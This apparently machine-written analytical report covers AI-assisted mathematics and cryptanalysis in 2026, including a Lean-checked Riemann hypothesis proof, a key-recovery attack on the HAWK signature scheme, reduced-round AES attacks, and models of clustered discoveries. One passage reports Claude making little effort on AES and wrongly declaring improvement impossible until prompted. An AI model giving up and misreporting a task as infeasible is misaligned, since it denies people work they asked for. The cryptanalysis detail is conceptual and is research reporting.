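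The case of Landau–Siegel zeros is harder to classify. These are hypothetical zeros of certain functions related to the primes, and number theorists had tried for decades to rule them out. An OpenAI proof did so in October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians were posting much shorter versions within weeks. Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had earlier mistaken an old Erdős result for a new one, shortened the proof to three pages using more elementary classical methods. This suggests that the insight had long been latent, but even a short proof can contain an idea that nobody could have found by combining existing results.

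The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against the essay's claim. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part ½, which limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. In August, Anthropic had published only a partial result from Claude's attempt to prove it. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof he had found with Claude, which also covers a wider family of functions. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check, including one by an independently written proof checker. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

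The proof relies on a great deal of existing mathematics. Tao wrote on the first day that it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

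The proof seems to use these tools in a new way. As *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains, the difficult part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over primes up to x, which must hold throughout very long ranges of x. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above ½, some of these sums would exceed the bound. To prove the bound, the argument chains together about √x *theta lifts*, which each turn one automorphic form into another. Theta lifts are a standard tool, but the length of this chain grows with x. Claude suggested that length, and it astonished Alpöge.

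No specialist could have derived this proof from the literature in a modest time, so it counts as new theory under this report's test, even though most of its parts are old. The essay's standard, a "substantial new conceptual framework", was higher. It is too early to say whether the chains of lifts meet it, because mathematicians are still working out how the proof works. Rubinstein's 265-page guide from November reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), which is much shorter, also leaves the central arithmetic estimate unproved. If later versions shrink as the Landau–Siegel proofs did, the new part may be smaller than it now looks.

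Alpöge spent months guiding Claude on the Riemann proof, using expert knowledge of the field, whereas the unit distance proof came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows that a mathematician and an AI system together can go well beyond recombination, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do unaided. We also can't learn much from it about the size of the insight overhang, since new theory doesn't draw on that overhang.

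## AI attacks on ciphers in 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had found the attack in about 60 hours, largely by combining published results. HAWK is therefore a good test of whether AI systems are finding insights about ciphers that were already implicit in published work.

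### A square grid in disguise

A signature scheme lets the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the public key can check the signature. HAWK, which Léo Ducas and three colleagues presented in December 2022, uses the simplest lattice, the square grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The public key describes the grid by a basis of skewed vectors, giving only their lengths and the angles between them. The signer also knows how to combine these vectors into short, perpendicular ones.

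A two-dimensional public key might consist of vectors u and v for which xu + yv has squared length 5x² + 26xy + 34y². The private key is the pair of perpendicular vectors 3u − v and −5u + 2v, each of length 1. To sign a message, the signer turns it into a point halfway between grid points, say ½u + ½v, and looks for a grid point close to it. Rounding the point's coordinates along the private vectors gives −u + v, at a distance of ½. Someone without the private key who rounds the coordinates along u and v gets u or v at best, each about 1.8 away. The verifier uses the public key to compute the distance and rejects the signature if it is too large.

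Recovering the perpendicular vectors is a case of the *lattice isomorphism problem*, which means finding the transformation that turns one given description of a lattice into another. In two dimensions, Gauss's method solves it quickly. But HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, has 1,024 dimensions. At that size, attackers use BKZ, a stronger relative of LLL that repeatedly finds the shortest vector within a block of β dimensions. Each search takes roughly 2^(0.292β) steps, so the block size largely determines how long the attack takes. HAWK's designers estimated that an attacker would need blocks of 452 dimensions.

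A table of inner products for 1,024 arbitrary vectors would make a very large public key. HAWK avoids this by treating each vector as a pair of polynomials, each with n whole-number coefficients, in a symbol ζ that satisfies ζⁿ = −1. A two-by-two table of polynomials then describes the whole basis, which keeps keys small and signing fast. Signatures are 555 bytes. The computations use only whole numbers, which was one of NIST's reasons for keeping HAWK in the competition. HAWK reached the third round on 14 May 2026 after an 18-month evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

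### What a symmetry would give away

A *symmetry* of a lattice (cryptographers say "automorphism") moves the lattice onto itself without changing any lengths. The square grid in two dimensions has eight, the rotations and reflections of a square. The corresponding grid in d dimensions has 2^d × d!, since the coordinates can change places and each can change sign. Someone who knows only the skewed basis can't easily write down most of these symmetries.

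In the small example, one symmetry sends xu + yv to (11x + 30y)u − (4x + 11y)v. An attacker who somehow learned this formula could solve for the vectors that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Setting 11x + 30y = x gives x = −3y, so one such vector is 3u − v, which is half of the private key.

Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice, such as multiplying everything by ζ, are public and reveal nothing secret. In 2024 Luo and three colleagues found another that anyone can compute. It undermined an assumption in HAWK's security proof, and the designers reworded the assumption to allow for it. Using standard assumptions about lattice reduction, Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who found one more symmetry could search a sublattice with at most half as many dimensions. Halving the dimension reduces the number of steps to its square root, so HAWK would lose half its bits of security.

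Van Gent and Pulles took the apparent difficulty of recovering a HAWK key as evidence that such a symmetry must be hard to find. They added that if the symmetry turned out to be easy to find, recovering a key might be easier than people assumed.

### The symmetry Claude found

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) describes an attack that Straznickas, Weis and Claude developed at Anthropic. The attack starts from the map τ, which replaces ζ with −ζ. For n = 4, τ turns a + bζ + cζ² + dζ³ into a − bζ + cζ² − dζ³. Since τ only changes signs, it is clearly a symmetry in the perpendicular coordinates. The attacker has to work out its form in the public coordinates.

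Let B be the secret table that converts public coordinates x into perpendicular ones. Converting, applying τ and converting back gives

B⁻¹ τ(Bx) = V τ(x), where V = B⁻¹ τ(B).

Anyone can compute τ(x), so the only unknown is V, a two-by-two table of polynomials. It has to meet two conditions:

1. Applying τ to V gives the inverse of V, because τ cancels itself when applied twice. V has determinant 1, so its inverse comes from swapping the two diagonal entries and changing the signs of the other two. The condition is therefore a set of linear equations.
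2. V has to turn the public key Q into τ(Q). Combined with the first condition, this also becomes a set of linear equations, and the attacker can compute all the coefficients.

V contains 4n whole numbers, but the whole-number solutions of these equations form a lattice of n dimensions, half as many as HAWK's. V is one of this lattice's n + 2 shortest nonzero vectors, and it is easy to recognise among them. Changing signs never makes an odd number even, so V's odd coefficients must be in the same positions as the identity table's. Among the shortest vectors, only V and −V meet this condition.

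To find these vectors, the attack uses a 2023 result by Ducas. For a disguised square grid in d dimensions, Ducas showed that it is enough to find shortest vectors in about d/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 itself this gives 513, which is no improvement on the designers' 452. The new lattice reduces it to n/2 + 1, or 257. However, the new lattice isn't quite a square grid, because n/2 − 1 of its perpendicular basis vectors are √2 times as long as the other n/2 + 1, so part of Ducas's proof fails. Straznickas and Weis replaced that part by adapting a 2024 argument by Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen.

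After finding V, the attacker follows van Gent and Pulles and collects the vectors that the symmetry leaves unchanged. These vectors form another disguised square grid, this one n-dimensional, and a second run of Ducas's algorithm produces a key that signs as well as the original.

All the earlier work on this problem that Straznickas and Weis knew of used a different map, complex conjugation, which replaces ζ by 1/ζ. With conjugation, the second condition is weaker and the lattice of solutions has 3n/2 dimensions. The number field has only three maps that cancel out when applied twice, and two of them give the better lattice. So by Gowers's measure of difficulty, a hint naming a map that works gives less than one bit of information to someone who already has the rest of the plan. The more valuable hint would have been to treat V itself as a short vector and build a lattice around it.

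### What the attack costs

In the designers' cost model, the attack reduces the work to recover a HAWK-512 key from 2^150 operations to at most 2^108, and a HAWK-1024 key from 2^288 to at most 2^182. This cuts the bits of security by 28 and 37 percent. These bounds are cautious because they count every search that the proof might need, about four million for HAWK-512. Under the heuristic assumptions that designers normally use, Straznickas and Weis estimate about 2^81 and 2^147, which is close to halving the bits of security. Nobody could carry out the attack on HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, and it still takes exponential time, whereas the attack on SIKE takes polynomial time.

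The attack does work on HAWK-256, a smaller version that the designers published as a challenge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the work required as 2^38, down from 2^64, though the technical paper gives the earlier figure as 2^62. These figures count only the main exponential term, so they understate the real work. The program recovered two HAWK-256 keys in a few hours each on a server with 96 processor cores, which can perform roughly 2^51 elementary operations in that time.

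### Sixty hours

Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together in a closed computing environment with Python, the mathematics package Sage and access to published cryptographic papers. They first reviewed the literature at length, then ran calculations and experiments. One copy began work on the key idea but abandoned it as infeasible. A second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

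The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. According to Anthropic, the operator's advice was mostly about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checks. This account comes from the company that sells the model, but anyone can check the result by running the published program to see whether it recovers a key.

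The model worked from existing papers, which it had been told to read, but it was still hard to tell where each part of the attack came from. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit the attack's components properly, and say that AI assistance makes this harder.

### How old the ingredients were

| Part of the attack | In print since | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
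| The map from ζ to −ζ | 19th century | A symmetry to look for |
| Ducas's algorithm | 2023 | Shortest vectors of a disguised square grid at half the dimension |
| Bambury and Nguyen's argument | 2024 | A way to extend this to grids that are slightly uneven |
| Van Gent and Pulles's method | May 2025 | A key from a symmetry |
| The lattice that contains V | 2026 | New |

For HAWK, which became public in 2022, T = 2022, I = 2025 and B = 2026. The ingredient age and the exposure time are both one year. The exposure time is about 13 months if it ends when Anthropic showed the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, or 14 if it ends with publication. Someone who regards van Gent and Pulles's step as routine would count from 2024 and get two years.

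The attack counts as recombination because its one new part is short and a specialist could have derived it quickly. But the exposure time was one year, much closer to that of the knapsack ciphers than to SIKE's eleven years. The attack shows that an AI system can exploit a new result soon after it appears, but it is weak evidence that many older results remain to be exploited.

Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, points out that the HAWK team also knew most of the ingredients well. Two of its members, Ducas and Pulles, had between them devised the algorithm and helped prove the theorem about symmetries. The attack on SIKE, by contrast, depended on a theorem from outside cryptography.

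Specialists had also been working on the same problem. In June 2025, for example, Chevignard and Mureau (2025) studied a fast method that works over certain other number fields, but it did not threaten HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent says that, in hindsight, only one modest step was missing. Ducas adds that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because you already know where you want to go.

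Van Gent and Ducas had both seen the answer by then, so the step may look smaller to them than it was. Pulles and van Gent had more than a year to take it. But other people came close at the same time without using this route, which supports van Gent and Ducas's view.

### What people found that summer

In *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (25 June 2026), Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues proposed an attack that would have been much worse for the scheme than Anthropic's. The attack repeatedly changes the public key at random, in ways that are easy to undo, until the key happens to produce an unusually easy problem. They argued that this would recover a private key in polynomial time if four number-theoretic assumptions held, but they did not claim a break because they had not yet tested those assumptions.

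Markku-Juhani Saarinen of Tampere University tested them over two days, using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to turn the paper into working code. Seventeen of 2,467 attempts succeeded for n = 8, and none of 51 succeeded for n = 16. Success depends on a certain count of ideal classes being small, and the average count rose from 242 for n = 8 to 87,330 for n = 16. Saarinen published the analysis in *HAWK "Guessing Game" is not Polynomial-Time* on 5 July 2026.

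By then Nelson and colleagues had already conceded the point in an update on 30 June. They wrote that their fourth assumption was not enough, because they had left out many ideals when counting, and that the algorithm appears to take longer than polynomial time. Independent experiments supported the other three assumptions. The attack therefore does not break HAWK at present. AI tools helped to refute it, and they also helped to find the attack that did weaken HAWK.

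A second human attack has held up. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) posted it in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* on 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement. They started from a 2025 result, which they had both worked on, that turns the HAWK key into a secret element α of a *quaternion algebra*, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. The attacker can look for the map that sends x to αxα⁻¹. This map leaves 1 unchanged, since α × 1 × α⁻¹ = 1, and also leaves every other number in the base field unchanged, so one of the algebra's four directions is already known. Removing that direction cuts the lattice from 2n dimensions to 3n/2, and a variant of Ducas's algorithm then halves that.

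| Attack on HAWK-512 | Date | Largest dimension searched | Steps for one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's algorithm, applied directly | 2023 | 513 | 2^150 |
| BKZ, as the designers estimated | 2025 | 452 | 2^132 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 30 July 2026 | 385 | 2^112 |
| Straznickas and Weis, with Claude | 28 July 2026 | 257 | 2^75 |

The last column uses 2^(0.292β) in every row. The designers' figure is heuristic, while the other three dimensions are proven, so the improvements are, if anything, larger than they look.

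Mureau and Pellet-Mary list a third attack from the same week that also needs 3n/4 + 1 dimensions. They found it striking that all three end in lattices built from perpendicular vectors of two lengths, one √2 times the other, and suspect the attacks are related. Even without Mythos, somebody would probably have weakened HAWK soon, though perhaps by less. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that another researcher had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a weaker attack by a different route, described in a draft dated 17 July.

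Cong Ling, one of Nelson's co-authors, wrote on NIST's forum on 30 July that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ling's group had presented another method at the Eurocrypt conference that year, which potentially reduces attacking HAWK to a search in n dimensions. Claude's attack requires a search in about half as many dimensions.

### The withdrawal

HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the public announcement, though they had known about the attack since June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they had confirmed the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, last updated in October, lists the scheme as withdrawn by its submission team.

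They could have restored HAWK's security by doubling its parameters, but its main advantage was its compactness. A participant on NIST's forum had already noted that HAWK-1024's public key and signature together were about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, a signature scheme NIST had standardized. Ducas told Leiden University that HAWK can still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.

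The attack does not apply to the related signature scheme Falcon or to lattice ciphers in general. A version of HAWK over certain other number fields would also avoid it, because complex conjugation is the only map of the required kind in those fields. Straznickas and Weis estimate that conjugation would still let an attacker reduce the block size by a little over a quarter. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote for general readers, points out that the symmetry came from the same structure that made HAWK small and fast.

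### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic published a second result by Mythos Preview on the same day, about the shared-key cipher AES. AES-128 applies the same scrambling operation to each block of data ten times. Cryptographers study versions with fewer of these *rounds* to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos found a faster attack on the seven-round version.

The attack belongs to an established line of research. The attacker must be able to choose 2^105 blocks of data and see the encrypted form of each. Collecting them at a billion blocks a second would take more than a quadrillion years, so the result matters only as a measure of the cipher's strength.

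Attacks of this type store intermediate results in a huge table and then look for matches. In the best earlier version, one stage had to try 256 possible values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos designed a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that doesn't depend on this quantity. As a much simpler example, suppose the table contains the list 3, 10, 4, and the attacker sees the same list with an unknown number added to every entry. The attacker can compare the differences between neighbours, 7 and −6, without guessing the number. Mythos's fingerprint takes more computation than the old lookup, but Mythos also found other ways to speed up the attack. Anthropic puts the overall speed-up at 200 to 800 times, depending on how one measures running time.

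Claude made little effort in its early runs. It ended them by reporting that no improvement was possible, and it called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The Anthropic researcher in charge replied that models tend not to attempt the problem because they think it is impossible. Claude then rewrote its own working instructions to search for new ideas and found some for attacking six rounds of AES, after which the researcher asked it to attack seven.

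Over the next three days the researcher sent only three substantive messages, telling the model to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, not to switch to an easier cipher, and to aim for hard findings. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The model had the fingerprint three days later. After a few more days of refinement, it had written about a billion tokens (word fragments), and the cost had again reached roughly $100,000.

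The unit distance problem had stayed open partly because few people seriously tried to disprove the conjecture. The model had the same handicap here, because a system that learns from the literature also learns which problems experts regard as hopeless, and so may not pursue an insight within its reach. But a few sentences of encouragement were enough to change its behaviour, much less than it would take to redirect a research field.

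Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct, because nobody can run it. The best previous attack of this kind dates from 2013, so the exposure time is 13 years if a specialist could have derived the fingerprint quickly. It seems more likely that the fingerprint is a new ingredient, which would make the exposure time zero.

### Weaker versions and other ciphers

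Anthropic also reported early results on other shared-key ciphers. LEA, an international standard for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent; the published attack needed more than 2^70 pairs. It improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. None of these results affects a full cipher, and Anthropic was still checking the details.

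Saarinen's AI experiments produced a new attack on some variants of the McEliece cipher, which relies on error-correcting codes. The attack extends a method that others published earlier in 2026. That method searches for certain secret directions in a space computed from the public key, while the new attack finds them with linear algebra.

Saarinen used it on a set of challenges from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which labels each one by the number of bits of work a crude search would need. When the competition closed in May 2024, the hardest challenge solved was labelled 83. The new attack solved the one labelled 252 in about six minutes on a laptop. It works only for particular parameters and does not threaten Classic McEliece, the standardized version. As in the HAWK case, the ingredients were months old, not decades old.

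### Why public-key schemes may be more exposed

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, judged that the attack on HAWK contains no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks it applies known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before, which he considers the kind of work AI systems excel at. He found the AES result much less interesting. It modestly improves on the 2013 attack, still takes about 2^89 cipher operations, and may not actually be faster once someone works out every detail.

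Green expects public-key schemes to be at greater risk than shared-key ciphers. The designer of a shared-key cipher can make it as messy as possible to leave attackers no mathematical structure to use. A public-key scheme needs structure that lets the holder of the private key reverse a computation that nobody else can. People have found only a handful of suitable mathematical problems. Green thinks that too few researchers have studied even the older ones, such as RSA, to rule out better attacks, and he is even less confident about codes and lattices.

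The history in earlier sections gives another reason to agree with him. Mathematicians study elliptic curves, number fields and lattices for their own sake, so theorems about them, such as Kani's, accumulate whether or not any cipher uses them. Hardly anyone except cryptographers studies the internal structure of AES, so there is much less outside literature that could contain a surprise. Of the breaks described earlier, only MD5 did not involve a public-key scheme, though choosing cases for their connection to old mathematics would tend to favor public-key schemes.

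The results of July 2026 only partly fit this expectation. The only complete scheme affected was a public-key one, but the largest improvement in an attack was against 13 rounds of LEA, a shared-key cipher. LEA has had far less attention than AES, so the amount of earlier scrutiny may matter as much as the type of cipher. Anthropic suspects that many ciphers in use have had too little scrutiny and still contain serious weaknesses.

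Green also thought the timing was somewhat lucky. Organisations are already replacing RSA and elliptic curves with ciphers meant to withstand quantum computers, so attacks found now can still influence which ciphers they adopt.

### Findings without published methods

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which called on 2 December for a faster move to post-quantum ciphers. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum ciphers by mid-2027, instead of several years from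 now.

The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate an ingredient age or an exposure time, or tell whether the models combined old results or created new ones. The companies' statement that the weaknesses "have always existed" does not show which, because it is true of every mathematical weakness, including those that take entirely new theory to find.

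## Whether wide search would produce jumps in clusters

Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography and announced them on the same day. If the insight overhang is large, such coincidences should become common, because a system that can find one latent insight can probably find many others at about the same time. *Clustered jumps* are large advances that arrive close together because one new capability or tool made them all reachable.

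### A stock and a rate

Suppose a field has N latent insights and researchers find each of them at a rate of λ a year. An insight that has waited for decades is then as likely to turn up next month as a recent one. After t years, the expected number of finds is

N(1 − e^(−λt)).

With N = 200 and λ = 0.02, the expected number of finds is about 4 in the first year, and an insight takes 1/λ = 50 years to find on average. If a new AI system raises λ to 1, the expected number is about 126 in the first year, 47 in the second and 17 in the third. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured N or λ for any field.

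New publications also add to the stock. If they add r latent insights a year, the number of finds per year at time t is

r + (λN − r)e^(−λt).

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the rate of finds falls to r. With r = 4, four insights became available each year before the new system arrived, and four were found. A few years after the burst, the field is back to four finds a year. In this model, better search leaves the long-run rate unchanged but cuts the average wait from 50 years to one. Finds made during the burst should therefore have long exposure times, and later finds should have short ones.

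A burst this sharp also requires λ to rise abruptly. In the last column below, λ starts at 0.02 and doubles every year, with no new insights.

| Year | λ jumps to 1, r = 0 | λ jumps to 1, r = 4 | λ doubles every year, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 128 | 4 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 | 8 |
| 3 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 26 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 41 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 51 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 41 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 15 |

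The gradual version peaks at 51 finds in the sixth year. Participants in the discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were describing this gradual pattern when they objected that a series of weaker systems would use up the easy gains before a strong one arrived.

λ also combines two things: how often anyone tries to find a given insight, and how likely each attempt is to succeed. A crowd of volunteers running an existing model can therefore cause a burst just as a better model can.

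### Easy and hard insights

Giving every insight the same λ is the model's least realistic assumption, and there is now good data against it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five AI models on the 68 difficult conjectures that Bloom chose. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

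Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with more money. It solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four. It solved Problem 1 in two attempts out of four, and Problems 548 and 571 in one out of three each. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

That is 14 successes in 192 attempts. If every attempt on every conjecture had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7 percent, and any given problem would be solved six times out of six in only about one of every seven million sets of six attempts. For this model, a few problems were easy and three were in between, and it did not solve the rest at any price Adamczewski and Bloom tried. The extra attempts yielded three more solutions and brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

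Problem 1 had been open since 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. A knapsack cipher needs this property so that each ciphertext decrypts to only one message. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set of n numbers. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra disproved this. Bloom found the argument more natural when he rewrote it in terms of lattices.

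If the insights differ in difficulty, each stronger model opens a new layer of them. Suppose the 200 insights lie in four layers of 50, a new model opens one layer each year, and λ is 1 within an open layer. The models find 32, 43, 48 and 49 insights in the first four years, which looks like steady progress, and 18 in the fifth, when no new layer opens. If the models search much faster, so that each exhausts its layer within weeks, the same 200 insights arrive in four separate clusters, one after each new model.

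*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gives an idea of how many problems lie in each layer of difficulty. It tested several models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of whole-number sequences, and found that the share they solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. In Gowers's measure of difficulty, each extra bit of hints a problem requires doubles the search, so a tenfold increase covers about 3.3 more bits. We would expect this steady rise if the conjectures were spread evenly over difficulty, with about 49 of them in every 3.3 bits.

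If that holds more generally, the timing of discoveries depends on when models improve. A model that made search ten times as efficient would solve another 49 of these conjectures at once, whereas the same gain spread over a year would solve about four a month. The hardest conjectures would also remain unsolved for a long time. The best score was 44 percent at $200 per conjecture, and extending the line to 100 percent gives about $80 million per conjecture, though nobody knows whether the line stays straight that far.

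### More pairs, and links with many uses

Recombination joins published results, and n results form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A thousand results form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form about two million. If a fixed share of pairs contains a latent insight, doubling the literature roughly quadruples the stock of these insights. Each new result can combine with every earlier one, so r grows with the literature, and the burst decays to a stream that keeps rising instead of staying constant.

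Martin Weitzman's economics paper *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic. In his model, researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, and successful combinations become material for further combinations. The number of possible combinations eventually outgrows any realistic research budget. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth may be people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than the supply of possible ideas. AI systems matter in this model because they make it cheaper to try a combination.

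New results already appear to be building on each other. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. The most celebrated one proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four other papers in the release cite the zeta function paper. The release also includes a proof that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, and that proof depends on two other new results in the release.

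A single link can also apply to many targets. Within about two years of the LLL algorithm's publication, lattice reduction had broken most of the well-known knapsack ciphers. The gluing technique behind the SIKE attack also broke B-SIDH and Séta. The mathematician Roman Sauer described a newer example in a comment in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). A favourite trick of his from ergodic theory, which replaces a geometric space with a kind of measurable layered object, and two papers that rely on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". Seven of Bloom's 68 problems concern Sidon sets, whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom think one new insight could conceivably answer all seven, though that would surprise them.

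Insights that depend on the same link arrive in clusters even if search never gets faster. Suppose the 200 insights form 20 groups of ten, each opened by a single link, and λ stays at 0.02. The average is still about four finds a year, but two years out of three have none and the others have ten or more. Knapsack ciphers were broken in a similar cluster between 1982 and 1984, without AI. A cluster is therefore weak evidence of a new capability unless its finds depend on different links.

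### The record since October 2025

Bloom's list of Erdős problems has the longest usable record. *The Erdős Gap* (Kowal, 2025) gives the figures for the first months, and the others come from the totals quoted in earlier sections.

| Period | Problems newly marked solved | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 111 | about 6 |
| October 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| October 2025 to early 2026 | about 100 | 20–25 |
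| 1–9 December 2025 | 9 | 30, at that pace |
| February to September 2026 | 93 | about 13 |

The pace quadrupled when people started using GPT-5 to search the literature, then fell by about half. The simple model predicts roughly this pattern when a stock is being used up, in this case published answers that nobody had matched to their questions. According to Kowal, AI tools had found existing solutions to almost a dozen of October's 23 problems. Problem 94, marked solved on 5 December, was answered in a 1995 paper by Lefmann and Thiele, which ChatGPT found thirty years later.

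However, the fit is loose. The last row includes problems that Bloom added during the year, some of which may have been solved already, so the true pace in 2026 was probably lower. The early solutions were also mostly existing answers that had been retrieved, while many of the later ones were new proofs. The 13 a month therefore probably combines a falling number of old answers with a rising number of new proofs.

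The new proofs came in larger and larger batches. After an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture on 20 May 2026, others used related techniques to solve more important problems within days, Quanta Magazine reported. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten advances by Astra, three of them on Erdős's problems. The 372 problems followed in October. By the end of that month, people and AI systems had solved 17 of a set of 68 problems, all open in August, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). The October release accounted for many of the 17.

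Damon Binder, who studies AI risk at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, looked at famous problems in all fields in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Of the 300 open problems Binder ranked highest, 95 were resolved in 2026. People working without AI resolved seven, and AI systems, alone or with people, resolved the other 88. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) summarises the result as about 25 years of ordinary progress in six months. That is a fiftyfold increase in the rate of progress, which happens to match the illustrative jump from λ = 0.02 to λ = 1.

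Solutions to open problems arrived in a cluster in 2026. But the count of solutions includes the Riemann hypothesis and other problems that may have needed new theory, so we can't tell from the count how much of the cluster came from an overhang.

### A draining stock or better models?

The number of solved problems can jump because a fixed model is working through a fixed stock of problems, or because models are improving. In the first case, solutions then become rarer and the remaining problems are harder. The 2026 results point to better models, because the batches grew from one result to ten to 372 and the problems became more important. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of his website to measure AI progress, partly because many of the solved problems were obscure and had been solved with small changes to standard techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom now describe the solutions to three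 famous problems, including the unit distance problem, as a watershed.

OpenAI decides what to attempt and when to publish, though, so controlled comparisons are better evidence. The simplest is to test a new model on an old list of problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus agent on the 492 OEIS conjectures, and it solved 44. The agent kept a population of partial proofs, had several copies of Gemini modify them, ranked the results, and sent difficult steps to a specialised prover. Adamczewski later gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same conjectures with only a few basic tools, and it solved 147 at a similar cost of about $10 per solution. The language models used in the two attempts were released three months apart.

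The list of conjectures was the same, so the extra 103 solutions must come from the model or from the way it was run, and Opus 4.8 had the simpler setup. But improvement wasn't smooth. On a random sample of 100 of these conjectures, the newest models in Adamczewski's study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only a few points higher than their predecessors.

Draining occurs when the list and the model both stay the same. Astra's 172 failed repeat attempts are the clearest case. It had already solved the problems it could, so trying again produced no new solutions.

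Fresh problems are useful too. First Proof (2026) tests AI systems on questions that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published, so the systems can't retrieve a published proof. In October, ProofCouncil, a system that runs on Astra, solved nine out of ten, and Astra alone solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round, at a higher cost. Using up a stock of old problems would not produce a rise on fresh ones, though ten problems is a small sample and the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

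Most of the increase during 2026 therefore seems to come from better models making new layers of results reachable, with a smaller burst of retrieval in late 2025. The best remaining test would be to compare exposure times, meaning how long each result's ingredients had been available. If models are working through a backlog of untried recombinations, early results should use older ingredients than later ones. This test would require identifying the ingredients of each of OpenAI's 372 results, as earlier sections did for a handful of ciphers.

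Adamczewski also gave models 476,000 mathematics papers to search, and it made no difference to their scores. This is some evidence that the models were not limited by access to published results. But they had already learned from much of that literature in training, and nearly half of the conjectures were about sequences whose entries cite no literature. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about problems where the missing piece is in a distant field.

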